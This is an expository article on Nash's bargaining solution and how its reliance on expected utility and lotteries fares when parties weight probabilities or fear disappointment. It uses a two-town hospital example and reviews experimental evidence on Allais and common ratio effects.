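# Bargaining over lotteries when the parties do not maximise expected utility

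## What does bargaining theory assume about lotteries?

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies how parties who could all gain by cooperating settle on one of the possible agreements. The parties might be an employer and a union negotiating over wages, or two states drawing up a trade treaty. The modern theory starts from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which represents a negotiation as a diagram and picks out a single point on it. Kıbrıs explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (2008) that some economists take this point as a prediction of what rational negotiators will agree, as Nash did, while others take it as the kind of advice an arbitrator might give.

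Nash let the parties agree on either a definite outcome or a lottery. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a known probability for each, such as a coin toss that decides whose plan goes ahead. He also assumed that each party values a lottery by its expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. These assumptions are separate, since the first is about which agreements the parties can make and the second is about how they judge them. The shape of Nash's diagram depends on both.

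### Outcomes, disagreement and the feasible set

A theorist sets up a bargaining problem by listing every agreement the parties could reach, including those nobody would want, and the outcome if they reach none. Each party has a utility for every item on the list, a number that represents how much it likes that outcome. With two parties, every agreement becomes a point on a plane, with party 1's utility on one axis and party 2's on the other. These points make up the feasible set. The disagreement point, d = (d₁, d₂), gives each party's utility if talks fail. Either party can bring about d by refusing to agree, but every other point needs the consent of both.

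Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, a course of lectures on microeconomic theory, sets the disagreement point, d, at what the parties get when events outside their control end the talks. For example, two inventors may lose their market to a rival while they argue over the proceeds. When a buyer can leave for another seller, what the buyer could get there is an outside option, which Osborne does not include in d.

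Nash idealised the parties as highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining, and fully informed about each other's tastes. In his example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions without money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, keeps his box, and receives Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5 on the utilities Nash made up for them. These numbers are on different scales, so they do not show that Bill benefits more than Jack.

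### Four axioms and one formula

In this paper, Nash wrote down conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and proved that only one rule meets them all. Modern treatments usually list four conditions. The paper does not model offers and counter-offers.

Under *efficiency*, the parties never settle on an agreement when another available agreement is better for both. Under *symmetry*, both parties get the same utility if swapping them leaves the feasible set and the disagreement point unchanged. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill. Under *invariance to the scale of utility*, the actual agreement stays the same if we double all of party 1's utilities or add ten to each. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so the new numbers describe the same preferences.

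The fourth axiom, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, has caused the most argument. Under this axiom, parties who would choose an agreement from a feasible set would still choose it if some of the other options were removed. Nash argued that two people who would settle on a given bargain anyway should be willing to promise in advance not to consider certain others.

The one rule that satisfies all four axioms selects the agreement that maximises

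(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

the product of the parties' gains over disagreement, among agreements that leave neither party worse off than d. This is the Nash solution. If theorists drop symmetry and keep the other axioms, they get a family of weighted versions, in which each gain carries an exponent for that party's bargaining power.

Economists have long complained that multiplying two people's utilities, as Nash's solution does, has no obvious meaning. Bastianello and LiCalzi (2019), in *The Probability to Reach an Agreement as a Foundation for Axiomatic Bargaining*, give the product a meaning by replacing the utilities with probabilities of acceptance. A mediator who must make a single proposal estimates the chance that each party will accept it. If the two chances are independent, their product is the chance that both accept, and the mediator maximises that. Unlike Nash's version, this one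 does not depend on how the parties rank lotteries.

The main rival to Nash's rule came from doubts about the fourth axiom. A party that loses its best prospects should perhaps have to settle for less, even when the old agreement is still available. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced that axiom with the condition that a party must not end up worse off when the feasible set expands without raising the other party's greatest possible gain. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the efficient agreement that gives each party the same fraction of its greatest possible gain.

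The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions can differ. Kıbrıs gives the example of a negotiation between the European Union and a country seeking to join it, over a tariff t between 0 and 1. The Union's utility is 1 − t, the candidate's is √t, and both get 0 if talks fail. The Nash solution maximises the product (1 − t)√t, which gives t = 1/3. Each side's greatest possible gain is 1, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution sets 1 − t equal to √t, which gives a tariff of about 0.38.

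### Expected utility and the independence axiom

Nash took his notion of utility from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which derives a party's numerical utilities from its preferences. The theory assumes that the party can rank any two lotteries, and that its rankings are transitive (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z) and continuous (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some lottery over X and Z is exactly as good as Y).

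The remaining condition is the independence axiom. If a party prefers lottery X to lottery Y, then it also prefers

pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z

for any third lottery Z and any probability p above zero. Mixing both options with the same thing in the same proportion leaves the preference as it was. Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, introduce the idea through a businessman described by the statistician Leonard Savage. He would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win the next election, and he would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would. So he should buy it without knowing who will win.

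The usual argument for the independence axiom is that the branches of a lottery exclude one another. A left shoe is worth more to someone who also has the right one, but nobody receives both X and Z from a draw between them, so Z cannot make X more or less valuable. Von Neumann and Morgenstern relied on this reasoning without stating the axiom. According to Fishburn and Wakker, the first published statements of it came from Nash and the economist Jacob Marschak, in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*. In *Nash was a first to axiomatize expected utility*, Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues (2016) judge it plausible, based on letters and personal communications, that Nash found the axiom on his own. But he did not argue for it and, as Bastianello and LiCalzi remark, gave no justification for assuming that bargainers maximise expected utility.

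Nash's version concerns options that a party likes equally: it can swap one for the other inside any lottery without gain or loss. That is enough to produce expected utility. Take the best and the worst outcome a party might face, and give them utilities 1 and 0. By continuity, any outcome X in between is exactly as good as some lottery over those two extremes. Call the chance of the best outcome in that lottery u(X). Now consider a lottery that yields X with probability p and Y otherwise. Swapping X and Y for their equivalents leaves a lottery over the two extremes, in which the best outcome has probability p·u(X) + (1 − p)·u(Y). That probability is the lottery's utility, so

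u(pX + (1 − p)Y) = p·u(X) + (1 − p)·u(Y).

Utility is linear in probability. Nash called this "the important linearity property", and he needed it for the next step.

### Why lotteries make the feasible set convex

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Suppose the parties can agree to X, to Y, or to a draw that selects X with probability p and Y otherwise. By linearity, each party's utility for the draw lies a fraction p of the way from its utility for Y to its utility for X. Because p is the same for both parties, the draw's point on the diagram lies on the straight line between the points for Y and X, and as p runs from 0 to 1 it covers the entire line. The same is true of any two feasible points, so the feasible set is convex.

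Kıbrıs gives the example of a couple deciding between the park and the movies on Sunday. They must be able to bind themselves to a coin toss, and each of them must value the toss at the average of the two outings. If they can't bind themselves, the points between park and movies are unavailable, and if either of them values the toss differently, its point may fall off the line. *Theories that replace expected utility* relax the second condition, while *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) extends bargaining solutions to non-convex problems to cover cases where randomisation is invalid or prohibited.

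Lotteries matter most when the options are discrete, and they are not always needed to make the feasible set convex. Osborne shows that the set is already convex when two risk-averse parties divide something they can cut anywhere, such as a cake. The tariff negotiation is similar, because the parties can choose any rate between 0 and 1.

### Two policies and a compromise

Suppose two towns have money for one hospital. Policy A builds it in the first town, policy B builds it in the second, and policy C, the compromise, pays for a modest clinic in each. If the towns disagree, they build nothing. Neither town benefits from a hospital in the other. Let the utilities be as follows.

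| Agreement | Party 1 | Party 2 | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Compromise C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.2025 |
| Fair draw between A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Disagreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the towns cannot use a lottery, C has the largest product of utilities. If they can, a fair draw between A and B has a larger one. A draw that selects A with probability p is worth p to town 1 and 1 − p to town 2, and the product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half. Adding some chance of C does not raise the product, because C's utilities sum to only 0.9 while those of A and B each sum to 1. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is also the fair draw, which gives each town half of its greatest possible gain. For C to be chosen under either rule, it would have to be worth more than 0.5 to each town.

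Without C, the towns have nothing to bargain over unless they can use a lottery, because neither A nor B gives both of them a gain. A lottery between A and B lets them reach an even-handed agreement even though each outcome is one-sided. Nash had such cases in mind when he noted that a fair bargain might use "a probability method to decide who is to gain in the end".

Convexity also ensures that the Nash solution is a single point. Suppose the only agreements were (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8), with disagreement at (0, 0). Both have a product of 0.24, so the formula does not select one. A fair draw between them gives each party 0.55, for a product of 0.3025. In general, if two different points tie for the largest product and that product is positive, the point halfway between them has a larger one. A convex set contains that halfway point, so neither of the two can be the solution.

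Nash's proof that his axioms lead to the product rule also uses convexity. He rescales the utilities so that disagreement is (0, 0) and the feasible point with the largest product is (1, 1). If some feasible point had utilities that summed to more than 2, a short step from (1, 1) towards it would stay inside the convex set and raise the product above 1, which is impossible. The whole feasible set therefore lies on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2, and Nash encloses it in a larger, symmetric region bounded by that line. Efficiency and symmetry make (1, 1) the solution for the larger region, and independence of irrelevant alternatives makes it the solution for the original set too.

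Without lotteries, this argument fails in the hospital example. C then has the largest product, and rescaling C to (1, 1) moves A to about (2.22, 0), which is above the line. With lotteries, the fair draw is rescaled to (1, 1) instead, and A moves to (2, 0), which is on the line.

Representing the negotiation as a diagram of utilities also assumes that nothing else about the agreements matters. Nash treated two agreements as equivalent if each party gets the same utility from both, so a fair draw worth 0.5 to each town counts the same as a policy that would certainly give each of them 0.5. Yet after the draw, one town has its hospital and the other has what it would have had without an agreement. Theorists call this reliance on utilities alone welfarism, and Kıbrıs notes that it has drawn criticism. For example, de Clippel (2009) objects in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with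 Lotteries* that very different negotiations can produce the same diagram, and that there is no straightforward argument for giving them matching solutions.

De Clippel also points out that the convex shape depends on the choice of scale. Squaring all the utilities in the table would not change any preference, but it would move the fair draw to (0.25, 0.25), well below the line between A and B. If the parties maximise expected utility, each has some scale on which its utility is linear in probability, and Nash's diagram is convex because he draws it on that scale.

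### Risk aversion is compatible with expected utility

Expected utility theory allows for risk aversion, which means preferring a sure amount to a lottery with the same average payoff. If a party's utility for m dollars is √m, a fair draw between $0 and $100 has an expected utility of 5, the same as $25 for certain, so the party would take a sure $40 over the draw, even though the draw pays $50 on average. The party's utility for money is curved, but its utility for lotteries is still linear in the probabilities, because it weights the utility of each outcome by that outcome's exact probability.

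In the hospital example, the figure of 0.45 already includes each town's attitude to risk. Under expected utility, it means that a town finds the clinics as good as a 45 per cent chance of the hospital. A more cautious town might find them as good as a 55 per cent chance of the hospital. If both towns felt that way, C would be worth (0.55, 0.55), its product would be 0.3025, and the Nash solution would choose it over the draw. A party can therefore prefer a compromise to a coin toss without violating expected utility.

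Caution affects the solution only when C is available. If A, B and disagreement are the only outcomes, each town either gets its hospital or gets nothing, so all it can want is a higher chance of the hospital. De Clippel shows that the parties' risk attitudes do not affect the solution in problems this simple, so two timid towns would end up with the same fair draw as two reckless ones.

Violating expected utility is different from being risk-averse. Suppose that party 1 likes C exactly as much as another policy, E, so that both have utility 0.45. Under expected utility, a coin toss between them has the average of their utilities, which is also 0.45, however risk-averse the party is. If the party would still rather have either policy for certain than toss a coin between them, no utility curve can represent its preferences. Such a party could value C at 0.45 and a fair draw between A and B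 at only 0.4. If both parties did so, both would prefer C to the draw that Nash's calculation recommends.

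## In what ways do people depart from expected utility?

In 1953, three years after Nash's paper, the French economist Maurice Allais published pairs of choices in which he expected reasonable people to break the independence axiom. Experimenters have since put versions of these choices to thousands of participants, many of whom broke the axiom, and economists have built theories to fit their answers. For bargaining, the most important difference between these theories is whether a party that finds two options equally good would find a lottery between them just as good, worse or better.

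### The common ratio and Allais problems

Each row of the table is a choice between two options. Any probability not listed is the chance of getting nothing.

| Problem | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Common ratio, first choice | 3,000 for certain | 80% chance of 4,000 |
| Common ratio, second choice | 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 |
| Allais, first choice | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million |
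| Allais, second choice | 11% chance of $1 million | 10% chance of $5 million |

The common ratio numbers come from a 1979 experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In the first choice, 80 per cent of participants took the safer option, and in the second, 65 per cent took the riskier one (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026, *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*).

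Each option in the second choice gives a 25 per cent chance of the matching option in the first choice, and otherwise nothing. Under the independence axiom, mixing both options with nothing in the same proportion cannot reverse a preference. If the utility of nothing is 0, someone who takes the sure 3,000 must have u(3,000) > 0.8·u(4,000). Someone who takes the 20 per cent chance of 4,000 must have 0.25·u(3,000) < 0.2·u(4,000), and multiplying by four gives u(3,000) < 0.8·u(4,000). No utility curve satisfies both conditions, no matter how risk-averse the person is.

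In the Allais problem, people also tend to pick the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. Both options in the first choice include an 89 per cent chance of $1 million. In the remaining 11 per cent, the safer option pays $1 million and the riskier one gives a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing. The second choice changes only the third lottery, replacing the shared 89 per cent chance of $1 million with an 89 per cent chance of nothing. Under the independence axiom, this change should not affect which option people prefer. But people who refuse the risk when the safer option guarantees $1 million tend to accept it when they will probably get nothing either way.

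### Three replacements for expected utility

One way to accommodate these answers is to let a party replace each probability with a weight. If it does so outcome by outcome, however, it can end up preferring a lottery that is worse in every respect. The economist John Quiggin avoided this problem in 1982 by weighting the chance of doing *at least* as well as a given outcome. In his theory, rank-dependent utility, the party ranks the outcomes from worst, x₀, to best, xₙ. If pⱼ is the chance of getting xⱼ or something better, the lottery's value is

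V = u(x₀) + w(p₁)·[u(x₁) − u(x₀)] + … + w(pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

In rank-dependent utility, a party values a lottery by starting with the utility of its worst outcome and adding the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one. Each gain is multiplied by w(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that better outcome. The probability weighting function w rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. If w(p) = p, the result is expected utility.

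In the earlier example, a party whose utility for m dollars is √m values a fair draw between $100 and $0 at $25 under expected utility. If it also has the weighting function w(p) = p², it gives the even chance of $100 a weight of only 0.25. The draw then has a utility of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, the same as $6.25 for certain.

Menahem Yaari's dual theory (1987) keeps the weighting function but makes utility equal to money:

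V = x₀ + w(p₁)·(x₁ − x₀) + … + w(pₙ)·(xₙ − xₙ₋₁).

With w(p) = p², the dual-theory party values the fair draw at 0.25 × $100 = $25. The expected-utility maximiser put the same price on it, but by discounting the money rather than the chance. Both would price any lottery with a single prize at p² times the prize. Their prices differ when there is a third outcome. For equal chances of $0, $36 and $100, the expected-utility maximiser would pay about $28.40 and the dual-theory party about $23.10.

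Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion (1991) leaves the probabilities alone. The party compares each outcome with what the whole lottery is worth to it, and gives extra weight to outcomes that fall short. If β is the size of that extra weight,

V = Σ pᵢ·u(xᵢ) − β × Σ pᵢ·[V − u(xᵢ)],

where the second sum covers only the outcomes with a utility below V. Since V appears on both sides, one has to solve for it. For the fair draw with square-root utility and β = 1, the equation is V = 5 − 0.5V, so V is 3.33, or about $11 for certain.

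Disappointment aversion can produce the common ratio answers. With β = 1, a party takes the sure 3,000 if the ratio of the utility of 3,000 to the utility of 4,000 is more than 0.67, and takes the 20 per cent chance of 4,000 if the ratio is less than 0.78. A party whose utility is proportional to money has a ratio of 0.75, so it does both. Rank-dependent utility can also produce these answers, though not with every weighting function. Diecidue, Schmidt and Zank (2008) prove in *Parametric Weighting Functions* that power functions such as p² rule out the common ratio effect, because multiplying two probabilities by the same factor leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged, although these functions allow the Allais answers.

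### Liking and disliking mixtures

Suppose a party gives options X and Y the same value, v. Let M be a lottery that yields X with probability q and Y otherwise. The party is averse to mixing if it values M below v, and likes mixing if it values M above v. An expected-utility maximiser is neutral and values M at v, because its utility is linear in probability.

Under rank-dependent utility, the answer depends on the curvature of w. Let pⱼ be the chance that X yields xⱼ or something better, and let rⱼ be the same chance for Y. For M, that chance is q·pⱼ + (1 − q)·rⱼ. A function is convex if its graph bends upwards, as the graph of p² does, and a convex w satisfies

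w(q·pⱼ + (1 − q)·rⱼ) ≤ q·w(pⱼ) + (1 − q)·w(rⱼ).

Multiply both sides by the step in utility u(xⱼ) − u(xⱼ₋₁), which is never negative, and add up over all the outcomes. The result is

V(M) ≤ q·V(X) + (1 − q)·V(Y) = v.

A convex weighting function therefore makes value convex in probability, so the party is averse to mixing. The inequality is strict if w is strictly convex and X and Y differ in at least one of these chances that corresponds to a positive step in utility. A concave function, such as √p, reverses the inequality, so the party likes mixing. The proof holds for any utility curve, so it also covers the dual theory.

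For example, suppose one of the towns bargaining over a hospital assigns a utility of 1 to the hospital, 0.45 to the clinic and 0 to getting nothing. If w(p) = p², the town finds the clinic as good as a 67 per cent chance of the hospital, since 0.67² is about 0.45. A coin toss between the clinic and that 67 per cent chance gives the town about an 84 per cent chance of getting at least a clinic and a 34 per cent chance of the hospital. The town values the toss at 0.84² × 0.45 + 0.34² × 0.55, or about 0.38, which is below the 0.45 it assigns to either option. If w(p) = √p, the town finds the clinic as good as a 20 per cent chance of the hospital, and it values a toss between those two at about 0.52, which is more than either is worth alone.

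Gul's party is neutral between two equally valued lotteries and any mixture of them. An outcome's score is its utility minus v, multiplied by 1 + β if that difference is negative. Under Gul's formula, a lottery is worth v exactly when its average score is zero. If X and Y are both worth v, any mixture of them also has an average score of zero, so it is worth v too.

Other theories of disappointment have different implications. David Bell's theory (1985) measures disappointment against the lottery's expected utility. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a party who is disappointment-averse in Bell's sense dislikes mixing a sure amount with a gamble. Two parties who both fear disappointment can therefore disagree about whether a draw makes things worse.

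| Theory | Sure sum worth as much as a fair draw between $100 and $0 | Attitude to mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, u = √m | $25 | Neutral |
| Rank-dependent utility, u = √m, w = p² | $6.25 | Averse |
| Rank-dependent utility, u = √m, w = √p | $50 | Likes it |
| Dual theory, w = p² | $25 | Averse |
| Gul's disappointment aversion, u = √m, β = 1 | About $11 | Neutral |

The selling price in the middle column is a poor predictor of the attitude to mixing in the last column. Gul's party would sell the draw for less than half of what the expected-utility maximiser would accept, yet both are neutral about mixing.

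None of the theories in the table can explain why a party would dislike tossing a coin between two *certain* outcomes it finds equally good. Under each theory, the toss is worth as much as either outcome, because the party gets the same utility whichever way the coin lands. The theories allow for aversion to mixing only when at least one of the options is itself risky, so a party that dislikes a toss between certain outcomes must object to the random draw itself.

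### Measuring the weighting function

Tversky and Kahneman estimated a weighting function in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), by asking 25 graduate students for the sure sums they found as good as various lotteries. They fitted the formula

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

and got a median γ of 0.61 for gains. With that value, a 1 per cent chance has a weight of about 0.06, a 10 per cent chance 0.19, an even chance 0.42 and a 90 per cent chance 0.71. The curve is concave at low probabilities and convex at high ones.

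This curve explains the common ratio answers. Going from certainty to an 80 per cent chance cuts the weight from 1 to 0.61, while going from a 25 to a 20 per cent chance cuts it only from 0.29 to 0.26. For a town with these weights, a 50-50 draw between the hospital and nothing would be worth 0.42, less than a clinic with utility 0.45. Such a town tends to dislike mixtures that involve large chances but like those that involve small ones, so it has no single attitude to mixing.

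The estimates come from a small sample and a single method of eliciting valuations. Shubatt and Yang find that the measured weighting depends on which method is used.

### Is the common ratio effect real?

The choices that Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1979 replicate well. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision under Risk*, gave 17 of the 20 original problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. In the pooled data, the original result held for 16 of the 17 problems, and for 12 of the 13 comparisons between problems that had supported prospect theory. The problem that did not replicate was a choice between possible gains, and participants split about evenly on it. The comparison that did not replicate paired this problem with a matching choice between losses, to test whether preferences reverse. The comparisons that test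 people's attraction to certainty replicated in every country. However, most effects were smaller than in 1979, and expected utility could account for about 44 per cent of the participants' pairs of answers.

These answers replicate, but they could result from error. Suppose everyone obeys the independence axiom and slightly prefers the safer option in both common ratio choices, but sometimes picks the wrong one. The difference in expected utility between the options is only a quarter as large in the second choice, so mistakes should be more common there. If 20 per cent of people make a mistake in the first choice and 45 per cent in the second, the share taking the safer option falls from 80 to 55 per cent, and an experimenter who compares the two shares will report a common ratio effect.

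To avoid this problem, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) had 900 people state the amounts that would make them indifferent between options, in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*. Mistakes cancel out on average if they push these amounts up as often as down. The valuations showed no systematic common ratio preference.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid dispute the method, proving that average valuations are biased under common models of error unless people are exactly risk-neutral. They prefer a stricter test based on choices, which requires most participants to take the safer option in the first choice and most to take the riskier one in the second. If people all share one preference and each picks the preferred option more than half the time, mistakes alone cannot produce this pattern. Of 143 earlier experiments, 41 per cent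 pass the test and 7 per cent show the reverse effect. Of the 2024 study's own choice experiments, 10 per cent pass and 10 per cent show the reverse.

The stricter test can still wrongly reject expected utility when the population is mixed. Suppose two thirds of a group prefer the safer option in both choices, but make no mistakes in the first and choose at random in the second, while the other third always take the riskier option. Then 67 per cent take the safer option in the first choice and 33 per cent in the second, although everyone's preferences satisfy the independence axiom. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that a test lenient enough to allow for this would almost never detect a real effect. In 10,000 simulated samples of people who did weight probabilities, the lenient test rejected expected utility 3 times and their test rejected it 9,727 times.

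Group percentages therefore don't settle the question, and repeated choices by the same person are better evidence. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich make each of 18 choices 11 times. They also recorded response times, because people decide faster when one option is clearly better. They inferred a preference for an option only if it was chosen more often than the alternative within every time limit (one second, two seconds and so on). About 89 per cent of cases met this condition, which does not depend on a particular utility curve or pattern of mistakes.

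Across three common ratio problems, between 52 and 65 per cent of the students whose preferences were clear preferred the riskier option when both options had low chances of winning, but only 9 to 14 per cent did when the safer option was certain. The Allais effect was weaker. The share preferring the riskier option fell from about 52 to 37 per cent in one problem and from 53 to 34 per cent in another, and a third problem showed no effect. These results are the best evidence that the common ratio effect reflects preferences, at least for probabilities close to those Kahneman and Tversky used.

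Results depend heavily on the probabilities used in the experiments. In 2026, McGranaghan and colleagues reanalysed 143 common ratio experiments, a third of which used Kahneman and Tversky's original probabilities, and 81 Allais experiments, 42 per cent of which used Allais's. They measured each effect as the share of participants who showed it minus the share who showed the reverse. The common ratio effect was 30 percentage points at the original probabilities and 19 at other probabilities. The Allais effect was 17 points at the original probabilities but −3 at others, where it disappeared on average.

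A theory of probability weighting would predict part of this. Echenique and Tserenjigmid modelled a person with such weights and checked 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. Only 383 produced a reversal, because in most of the others one option was so much better that the person would pick it in both choices. A person can therefore violate expected utility and still look consistent with it in most of the decisions an experimenter might choose.

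### Do people like or dislike mixing?

Early studies found that people often departed from neutrality, but the direction varied between studies. The 2026 experiment by McGranaghan and colleagues was much larger and covered a wider range of probabilities. They recruited 2,102 people online and asked each for valuations and then for choices, using 20 combinations of probabilities in all.

In one set of questions, participants said how large a prize would make an even chance of winning it as good as a sure $15. The average answer was $38. They then answered the same question about a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of $15, a 10 per cent chance of the prize and a 10 per cent chance of nothing. This lottery is a four-to-one mixture of the sure $15 and the first gamble, so someone neutral about mixing would give the same answer both times. The average answer fell to $29, so participants on the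 whole liked the mixture.

Participants preferred mixtures at most of the probabilities tested, and the preference grew as either the chance of winning the gamble or the gamble's share of the mixture fell. It almost vanished close to the classic Allais and common ratio numbers, which may be why earlier work missed it. Choices between pairs of options showed the same pattern as valuations. The most common combination was a common ratio effect, a *reversed* Allais effect and a preference for mixtures, which none of the leading theories examined allows.

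McGranaghan and colleagues propose a new theory in which a person adds a bonus for "upside potential" to a lottery's expected utility. The bonus is the chance of winning anything multiplied by the expected value of the winnings. The mixture offers higher expected winnings than a sure $15 and a better chance of winning something than the gamble alone. The researchers designed the theory around their own data, so it still needs an independent test.

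Responses varied widely around the averages, and even the most common pattern accounted for only 15 per cent of observations. By one estimate, real differences between people explain about a quarter of the variation in measured attitudes to mixing, and the rest is noise. An arbitrator who asked a party only once about its attitude to a draw would therefore learn little.

Other experiments have examined whether people randomise on purpose. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015), Agranov and Ortoleva told participants that questions would be repeated, then repeated them, sometimes far apart and sometimes in a row. A large majority gave different answers in both cases. Forgetting cannot explain why someone changes an answer to a question just asked. If the experimenter picks one answer at random to count, giving different answers creates a lottery between the options.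 Agranov and Ortoleva also found that people who switched between consecutive repeats tended to switch between distant ones, which suggests that some apparent noise is deliberate. Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, replicated the core findings while tracking participants' mouse movements.

Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2018) offered randomisation openly, and 53 per cent of their participants let a free coin flip decide. But designs of this kind can detect only a liking for randomisation, because a participant who dislikes it gives the same answer every time, just as one who prefers that option does.

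Taken together, the newer experiments count against the assumption that people who violate expected utility generally dislike mixtures. A liking for mixtures is at least as well supported. The experiments used small sums and known odds, whereas people face unknown odds in Ellsberg's problem. Participants also chose for themselves rather than negotiating over a draw that would determine someone else's payoff.

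### Experience and explanation

If departures from expected utility were mistakes, they should fade as people learn. Roel van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker tested this in *Learning in the Allais Paradox* (2006). Choices moved towards expected utility when participants could both think and see the results of their gambles, but moved less when they could only think. Repetition alone does not seem to remove the departures, since they survived 11 rounds without feedback in the Zurich experiment. Parties to a treaty or a long-term contract get little of this feedback because they may face such a lottery only once.

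Explaining an inconsistency to people can also change their choices. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck first asked participants which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy. Many chose the standard ones, broke them in later choices, and then revised those choices when the experimenters pointed out the conflict. General knowledge of a bias seems to have less effect. Ruggeri and colleagues found that people who had heard of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, answered slightly differently in only 2 of the 13 comparisons. The liking for mixtures was just as clear among participants who passed both of the 2026 experiment's comprehension checks, so simple confusion does not explain it.

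There is no agreed way to tell which departures from expected utility are mistakes. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, compared three methods: looking for specific misconceptions, asking people how confident they are, and checking whether the same behaviour appears in a related problem where it is objectively wrong. The methods classified different risky choices as mistakes and supported conflicting conclusions about people's genuine preferences. An arbitrator who wanted to respect a party's real aversion to a lottery but correct its errors would get a different answer from each method.

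## What happens to the set of possible agreements when expected utility fails?

Suppose an arbitrator decides to respect the two towns' attitudes to chance, whether or not they satisfy the independence axiom. The towns can still agree on policy A or B, each of which gives one town the hospital, on policy C, which provides clinics, or on a lottery over these policies. Probability weighting does not change the value of a certain outcome, so the three policies keep their places on Nash's diagram. It does move the lotteries, and can move them far enough to change the solution.

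### The hospital example with weighted probabilities

Under rank-dependent utility, a draw that selects A with probability p and B otherwise is worth w(p) to town 1 and w(1 − p) to town 2. The table lists both values for three such draws. The last column uses the curve that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992.

| Chance of A | w(p) = p (expected utility) | w(p) = p² | w(p) = √p | 1992 curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
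| 90% | (0.90, 0.10) | (0.81, 0.01) | (0.95, 0.32) | (0.71, 0.19) |
| 75% | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.56, 0.06) | (0.87, 0.50) | (0.57, 0.29) |
| 50% | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.42, 0.42) |
| Product for the 50% draw | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.50 | 0.177 |
| Nash's choice (C has product 0.2025) | Fair draw | C | Fair draw | C |

Under expected utility, the draws form a straight line between A and B. With w(p) = p², they curve inwards towards the disagreement point, and the fair draw has less than a third of C's product. With w(p) = √p, they curve outwards along a quarter circle. The fair draw is then worth 0.71 to each town, or 1.41 in total, although the towns will build only one hospital. A concave weighting function like this one always keeps the set convex, because every mixture of two agreements lies on or beyond the straight line between them.

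Because the 1992 curve changes from concave to convex, one might expect its frontier to bend both ways. In fact every draw between A and B falls below the straight line. Adding the two towns' values gives

w(p) + w(1 − p) = [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1 − 1/γ),

which is less than 1 for any p strictly between 0 and 1 if γ is below 1. The town with the small chance overrates it, but not by enough to offset how far the other town underrates its large one.

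Lotteries that include C do not fill the gap. With w(p) = p², a 50–50 lottery between A and C is worth (0.59, 0.11), while the midpoint of the line between them is (0.725, 0.225). The feasible set juts out at C and curves inward on either side. No lottery over the three policies has a larger product than C with this function or the 1992 curve.

Both towns prefer C to the fair draw in these two cases, so the arbitrator can reject the draw without Nash's formula. In general, both prefer C if its utility is above w(0.5). The result for the 1992 curve is fragile, because if γ were 0.69 instead of 0.61, w(0.5) would be 0.454 and the towns would prefer the draw. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, reports that estimated curves typically cross the line w(p) = p at about one third, so people outside the 1992 sample also tend to underweight an even chance. It is much less certain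 how much a particular party underweights it.

How the arbitrator arrived at the utility of 0.45 also matters. The chance of the hospital that a town considers as good as the clinic depends on both this utility and the town's weighting function. With the 1992 curve, that chance is about 56 per cent. If the arbitrator asks the town for this chance directly and the answer is above one half, the town prefers C to the fair draw, whatever its weighting function.

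The frontier can bend inwards even when the parties are neutral about mixing, as they are in Gul's theory of disappointment aversion. In that theory, a chance p of the hospital is worth p/[1 + β(1 − p)]. With β = 1, the fair draw is worth only 0.33 to each town, and a draw with a 75 per cent chance of A is worth (0.60, 0.14). Nash's straight lines require more than neutrality, because value must be linear in probability even when the options being mixed are not equally good.

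Köbberling and Peters studied bargaining under rank-dependent utility in *The effect of decision weights in bargaining problems* (2003). They gave axioms for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in this setting but excluded the Nash solution, partly because it may not be unique when the feasible set is non-convex. In the hospital example, the two solutions agree in every column of the table because the towns' positions are symmetrical.

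### When the parties can average outcomes instead

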